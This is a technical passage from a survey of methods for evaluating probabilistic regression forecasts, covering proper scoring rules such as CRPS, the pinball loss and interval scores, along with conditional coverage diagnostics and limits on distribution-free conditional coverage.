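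He therefore suggests checking the coverage of the interval within 1.96 predicted standard deviations of the mean. For a t distribution with the right variance and more than 3 degrees of freedom, this interval covers 95% of outcomes to within half a percentage point, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the distribution's exact shape. The test was usable on 23 of the 33 datasets, compared with 17 for the average squared z-score. Of those 23 datasets, 18 passed and 5 failed, all 5 because coverage was slightly too high, at most 97%. Where both tests were usable, they gave the same result on 13 datasets and different results on 4.

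The remaining ten datasets had tails too heavy even for the coverage test. The method also works only at the 95% level. Pernot expected 67% coverage at one standard deviation, but every dataset had more.

A 95% interval can have the right coverage even when the predicted distribution has the wrong shape. Suppose the outcomes follow a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, and the model predicts a standard normal. The 95% interval covers almost exactly 95% of outcomes, and the Gaussian NLL is the lowest possible. But 13.1% of outcomes fall in each of the two middle quantile intervals and 7.2% in each of the two outermost, so the QICE is 2.0%, well above the 0.76% that a perfect model would average on 1,000 outcomes.

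## Measures that detect what the coverage error misses

A forecast that ignores its input can have a quantile interval coverage error (QICE) of zero, because pooling the outcomes cancels its errors at different inputs. Proper scores avoid this by comparing each prediction with its outcome before averaging. Tests of conditional coverage search for inputs where the intervals contain too many or too few outcomes.

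### The continuous ranked probability score

For a predictive cumulative distribution F and an outcome y, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[y ≤ t])² dt.

For each threshold t, F(t) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most t, and the integrand is the squared penalty for that yes-or-no forecast. If the true probability is G(t), the expected penalty is G(t)(1 − G(t)) + (F(t) − G(t))². Integrating over all thresholds gives

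expected CRPS = ∫ G(1 − G) dt + ∫ (F − G)² dt.

The first integral depends only on the true distribution. The second is zero only if F equals G, so the CRPS is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel state this for distributions with a finite mean. The formula contains no density, so it also works for predictions that give a single value a positive probability, such as a 40% chance of no rain.

Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form for a normal prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Lower is better throughout this section, so it reads

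σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ

and φ is the standard normal density. A standard normal prediction scores 0.23 if the outcome is 0 and 1.45 if it is 2.

The CRPS of a set of samples subtracts half the mean distance between them, and that mean can include or exclude pairs of a sample with itself. The samples 1, 2 and 6 with an outcome of 3 scored 0.89 with these self-pairs included. Excluding them raises the mean distance from 2.22 to 3.33 and lowers the score to 0.33. Waghmare and Ziegel give the version without self-pairs as an unbiased estimate of the score of the distribution the samples were drawn from. For a correct forecast with S samples, including the self-pairs multiplies the expected CRPS by 1 + 1/S. That is a 1% increase for 100 samples, which can matter when two models have similar scores.

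### The pinball loss and the interval score

The true quantile minimizes the expected pinball loss, also called the quantile score. Slightly raising a predicted quantile at level τ increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit for every outcome below the prediction and reduces the loss by τ per unit for every outcome above it. These changes cancel on average when a share τ of outcomes lies below the prediction, which is the definition of the true quantile.

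The CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. Averaging over only a few levels gives a rough approximation. In the running example, where y is normal with mean x and variance 1, the correct forecast has a CRPS of 0.564, but twice its average loss at the nine deciles is 0.617, because the deciles leave out the tails, where the loss is smaller. A CRPS computed from nine quantiles is therefore not comparable with one computed from samples. QICE with ten intervals uses the same nine deciles, so anyone who can compute it can also compute these pinball losses.

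The interval score applies to a central interval from l to u that should miss a share α of outcomes. It is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end if the outcome falls outside the interval. A 90% interval from 2 to 10 scores 8 if the outcome is 7 and 8 + 20 × 2 = 48 if it is 12. The score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of the two ends, so it is proper too.

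Gneiting and Raftery tested the interval score on a simulated series. If the current value is c, the next value is normal with mean c/2 and standard deviation |1 + c/2|. They made 100,000 one-step forecasts with each of three kinds of 95% interval.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles, given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Quantiles of the series as a whole | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
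| Shortest on average with 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Coverage can't distinguish the three forecasts. Average width ranks the last one best because its interval shrinks to a single point when the next value is most uncertain. The interval score ranks the true quantiles best.

### Three scores, three rankings

The table scores the correct forecast in the running example and three wrong ones.

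| Forecast for input x | NLL | CRPS | 90% interval score | QICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean x, standard deviation 1 (correct) | 1.42 | 0.564 | 4.13 | 0 |
| Mean x, standard deviation 2 | 1.74 | 0.656 | 6.58 | 6.2% |
| Mean x, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.610 | 6.27 | 6.4% |
| Mean 0, variance 2 (ignores x) | 1.77 | 0.798 | 5.83 | 0 |

All three proper scores rank the correct forecast first, but each ranks a different wrong one second. For the negative log-likelihood (NLL), it is the forecast with doubled spread, narrowly ahead of the forecast that ignores x. For the CRPS, it is the forecast with halved spread, because its mean is right and the CRPS penalises overconfidence only lightly. For the 90% interval score, it is the forecast that ignores x, the only wrong forecast whose intervals have the right coverage on average. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude from such disagreements that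 one should choose the score to suit the application.

On real forecasts, too, the best spread depends on the score. Gneiting and Raftery studied 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead with an ensemble of five simulations. The ensemble was overconfident, with a typical error of 3.30 millibars in its mean but a typical spread of 2.13. They replaced it with a normal distribution centered on the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation r times the ensemble's. The logarithmic score was best at r = 2.41, the CRPS at 1.62 and the 90% interval score at 1.72. The 90% intervals reached their target coverage at r = 2.11, so tuning r by the CRPS would leave them too narrow.

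Gneiting and Raftery attribute the high value of r at which the logarithmic score is best to cases in which the five simulations nearly coincided, because the score penalizes predictions severely in those cases unless r is large. If some r had given the true distributions, every proper score would have been best at that r, given enough data. A gap between the best values of r for different proper scores is therefore a sign that the family of predictions is wrong.

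### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

An average score mixes faults of different kinds. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a split, common in meteorology, that separates them:

expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the expected score from always predicting the pooled distribution of all outcomes. Discrimination is how much that score would improve from instead predicting, for each forecast, the true distribution of the outcomes that follow it. Miscalibration is the extra penalty for reporting the original forecast rather than that true distribution. The table splits the CRPS into these three terms (rounding can shift a total by 0.001).

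| Forecast for input x | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| Mean x, standard deviation 2 | 0.092 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.656 |
| Mean 0, variance 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Mean −x, variance 5 | 0.697 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 1.262 |

The forecast that ignores x is calibrated but has no discrimination, a fault that QICE cannot detect. The forecast with mean −x also has a QICE of zero, but its miscalibration is large, because outcomes are near −2 when the forecast is centred on 2. It has full discrimination, since the forecast determines x. Quantile recalibration couldn't remove this miscalibration because it applies the same correction to every forecast, whereas the miscalibration term in this split allows a separate correction for each one.

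Estimating the split on real data is harder. Most predictive distributions occur only once, so the evaluator must assume that similar forecasts precede similar outcomes. The uncertainty term is easier to estimate because it needs only the pooled outcomes, and it gives the score a scale. The skill score is the fraction by which a forecast improves on the pooled distribution. For the CRPS, it is 29% for the correct forecast and zero for the one that ignores x. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

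### Where the CRPS and the pinball loss are weak

The CRPS has the units of the outcome. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the CRPS by 100, so its average over datasets with different units means little. Noisy inputs also dominate the average within a dataset. If the true standard deviation is 1 for half of the inputs and 10 for the rest, doubling the predicted standard deviation adds 0.09 to the CRPS in the low-noise half and 0.92 in the high-noise half, but it adds 0.32 to the NLL in both. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a scaled version by David Bolin and Jonas Wallin that corrects for this dependence on scale.

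The CRPS also penalizes errors in the tails only slightly. In the earlier bank example, underestimating the worst tenth of losses raises the expected CRPS by 0.003, about 1% of the increase from ignoring x in the running example. The same error raises the expected NLL by 0.17, about half of the increase from ignoring x. No proper score is fully reliable at detecting tail errors. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under weak conditions, for any distribution there is another with an almost identical expected score but a different kind of tail.

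Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues argue in *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2021) that the pinball loss strikes an arbitrary balance between calibration and sharpness. They prove that for any model with perfect average calibration on a finite dataset, another model has a lower pinball loss at every quantile level but worse calibration. For example, if no input repeats, a model can memorize the data and predict the observed outcome for every quantile. Its pinball loss is then zero, but 100% of outcomes lie at or below its predicted 10th percentile.

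Memorizing does not help on new data, where the true quantiles have the lowest expected loss. But Chung and colleagues also found the problem on test data. In a synthetic experiment, a network's test loss kept falling during training while its calibration worsened, and the version chosen on validation data made sharper predictions than the true noise justified. The table above shows the same trade-off, since the CRPS is better for a miscalibrated forecast with half the true spread than for a calibrated one that ignores x. Whether this is a fault depends on the use, as a user who can recalibrate should prefer the miscalibrated forecast.

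Their benchmark results are evidence against the objection to using pinball loss for evaluation. On eight standard regression datasets, their method MAQR, which estimates quantiles from the errors at neighbouring inputs, had the best average calibration on seven. It also had the best pinball loss overall, ahead of a network trained to minimize that loss. The pinball loss was thus a poor training objective in these tests, but it could still be used to pick out the better model.

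### Coverage by group

The most direct test of conditional coverage divides the test points into groups by their inputs and computes the coverage in each. In the running example, the 90% interval of the forecast that ignores x covers 96% of outcomes when x is within one standard deviation of its mean and 77% otherwise. Researchers summarize many groups by averaging the absolute gaps between coverage and target, a measure called CovGap, or by reporting the worst group. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) lists CovGap among the most common measures and cites papers from 2025 and 2026 that use it.

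The groups have to be defined by the inputs. Grouping test points by outcome makes even correct intervals appear to fail, because they miss the extreme outcomes by design. Chung and colleagues want calibration to hold in every sizeable subset of inputs, and approximate this by drawing random subgroups of the test set and reporting the worst calibration error. But a random subgroup is only a smaller test set, so the forecast that ignores x would do as well on it, on average, as the correct forecast. MAQR was best on this measure on six of the eight datasets, but that may be little evidence beyond its lead in average calibration.

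Small groups make all of these measures noisy. With 20 groups of 50 outcomes each and correct 90% intervals, the worst group's coverage averages about 81.5%. Like QICE, CovGap is expected to be above zero even when the intervals are correct, and for five groups of 300 outcomes it averages about 1.4 percentage points.

To compute worst-slab coverage, the evaluator draws many random directions in the input space and, along each, finds the band with the lowest coverage that still holds a minimum share of the points. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to choose groups in advance. With many input variables, however, some band will have low coverage by chance.

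### Interval width and coverage

*Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021) derives a test that needs no groups. If an interval covers the outcome with probability 90% at every input, its width is independent of whether it covers the outcome, so any correlation between the two over the test set indicates a fault. The paper also uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a more general measure of dependence, to detect nonlinear relationships.

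In one synthetic dataset, 80% of the points belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority with noisier outcomes. A network trained with the pinball loss to produce 90% intervals covered 80% of the majority and 68% of the minority on test data. The average widths were 1.55 and 6.45, so the wider intervals missed more often. Adding the correlation between width and coverage to the training loss as a penalty raised coverage to 86% and 83%. The majority's intervals barely widened, while the minority's grew to an average width of 9.33.

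Independence is necessary for correct conditional coverage but doesn't guarantee it. The forecast that ignores x passes because its intervals have constant width, which can't correlate with anything. The penalty can also improve the measure without improving the intervals. It reduced the correlation on all nine real datasets, but on two of them the gap between worst-slab coverage and overall coverage grew by about half. On one of these, Naval, the average width rose from 0.56 to 1.49 with no gain in overall coverage. Feldman and colleagues describe the improvement in conditional coverage as consistent, though.

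### Predicting which outcomes the intervals miss

Braun and colleagues turn the question into a prediction task. If 90% intervals are right at every input, then no classifier that sees the inputs can predict which outcomes fall inside better than by always answering "90%". Their test has these steps:

1. Record for each test point whether the outcome fell inside its interval.
2. Split the test points into five parts. Train a classifier on four parts to predict from the inputs whether the outcome falls inside, apply it to the fifth part, and rotate until it has scored every point.
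3. Where the classifier predicts a coverage above 90%, add 0.1 for an outcome inside the interval and subtract 0.9 for a miss. Where it predicts less than 90%, reverse the signs.
4. Average these values over all test points.

At an input where the true coverage p is above 0.9, a classifier that correctly predicts this scores 0.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = p − 0.9 on average. If it picks the correct side of 0.9 at every input, its average score estimates the average absolute gap between true coverage and 90%. Every mistake lowers the expected score, so the test tends to understate the gap. Braun and colleagues call this measure the L1 version of the excess risk of the target coverage. For the forecast that ignores x, an ideal classifier would give a gap of 8.2 percentage points.

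The comparison with older measures used simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the spread of the outcomes. One set of 90% intervals had constant width and the other used the true quantiles. The table gives results on 1,500 test points.

| Measure | Constant width | True quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-based gap | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| CovGap, groups found by clustering | 0.016 | 0.014 |
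| Worst-slab coverage (target 0.90) | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Correlation of width and coverage | 0.000 | 0.019 |

The true average gap for the constant-width intervals was 0.098. Only the classifier distinguished these intervals from the correct ones. The clusters mixed inputs with high and low spread, the worst slab wrongly suggested that the correct intervals fail, and the correlation was necessarily zero for constant widths. The simulation favors the new method because its seven irrelevant inputs make clustering nearly useless. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that grouping works well with a single input.

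The result depends on the classifier. On eight large regression datasets, the best classifier recovered an average of 73% of the largest gap that any classifier found, while simple clustering recovered 34%. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, which recovered 69%. A value near zero may therefore mean either that coverage is right everywhere or that the classifier failed to detect where it is wrong.

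The test also covers only one interval. It would show almost no error in the unfocused forecaster's central 90% interval, because the forecaster's errors in the two halves of the inputs cancel. The same test on the predicted 10th percentile, with a target of 10%, would show a gap of 7.4 points. To assess the whole distribution, an evaluator can repeat the test at each of the nine deciles.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

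Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average for any distribution of the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how far this guarantee can be strengthened. In its example, a doctor's 95% intervals could have the right coverage on average and still miss the true value for every patient under 25. The paper restates an earlier result by Vladimir Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman that if a method guarantees 95% coverage at every input for every distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length wherever inputs do not repeat.

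Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to 95% coverage within every group of inputs that has a probability of at least 10%. A crude way to meet it is to make 99.5% intervals. These miss 0.5% of all outcomes, so even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the inputs, that group has a miss rate of 5%. The main theorem is that no method can do essentially better.

The proof uses the fact that a finite sample can't show whether the most extreme outcomes belong to a particular group of inputs. We can draw a huge pool of input–outcome pairs from the true distribution and treat the pool as a distribution itself. A tenth of its pairs are extreme, meaning that their outcomes are among the most extreme 10% under the true distribution. No input repeats in the pool, so the inputs of the extreme pairs form a group with probability 10%, and the guarantee requires the method to cover 95% of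 their outcomes. A training set drawn from the pool almost never contains the same pair twice, so it looks just like one drawn from the true distribution. The method must therefore behave the same way on the true distribution and cover 95% of the extreme outcomes there too, which requires very wide intervals.

For normal outcomes with constant variance, a 99.5% interval is 43% wider than a 95% interval. Guaranteeing coverage for groups as small as 1% of the population requires intervals 78% wider than the 95% interval, and the required width grows without limit as the groups shrink. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for inference about the conditional mean and median.

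The theorem rules out only guarantees that hold for every distribution and every large group. A model can still be right at every input, and a test can still expose one that is wrong. For groups fixed in advance, such as age bands, a conformal method can guarantee coverage in each by calibrating on that group's errors. Barber and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups by giving each input the widest interval that any of its groups requires. The intervals stay close to the best possible width if the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data, for example all balls in a space with few input variables. Methods can also approach correct coverage at each input as the data grow, if the true distribution changes smoothly with the input. MAQR relies on this smoothness. Chung and colleagues did not run it on their nuclear fusion data, partly because estimates from neighbouring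 points become unreliable with 468 input variables.

### What papers of 2026 report

Few papers report a check at particular inputs, and most of those concern prediction intervals. The table lists measures from six papers. Five are from 2026, and Braun and colleagues posted the sixth in December 2025 before publishing it at a 2026 conference.

| Paper | Task | Measures include |
|---|---|---|
| Biggs and Willis | Regression with text descriptions | Gaussian NLL, CRPS, mean absolute error |
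| Ye and colleagues | Time series | QICE, CRPS, mean absolute error |
| Wang and colleagues | Time series | A version of QICE, coverage of 95% intervals |
| *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* | Quantile regression | Coverage of 90% intervals, relative width, a combined score |
| Boruah | Steel strength | Coverage overall and by group, width |
| Braun and colleagues | Conformal prediction | Classifier-based gap, size of the prediction sets |

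Six papers are too few to establish how common each combination is, but in these papers the choice of measures follows the form of the prediction. Papers on diffusion and language models compute scores from samples, so they report the CRPS with either a Gaussian NLL or QICE. Papers on intervals report coverage and width, which can't reveal intervals that are too narrow for some inputs and too wide for others. Combining the CRPS with QICE detects more kinds of error, since the CRPS penalizes a forecast that ignores its input and QICE measures whether the predicted probabilities are right on average.

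When a paper reports both the CRPS and the mean absolute error, readers can use their ratio as an additional check. For a correct normal forecast, the CRPS is 71% of the mean absolute error, whatever the units. The ratio rises to 82% if the predicted spread is twice the true one and to 76% if it is half. It is 97% on the hourly transformer data for TimeDiff, the baseline of Ye and colleagues whose samples have almost no spread. The forecast that ignores x also has a ratio of 71%, so this check, like QICE, cannot replace a comparison of the scores.
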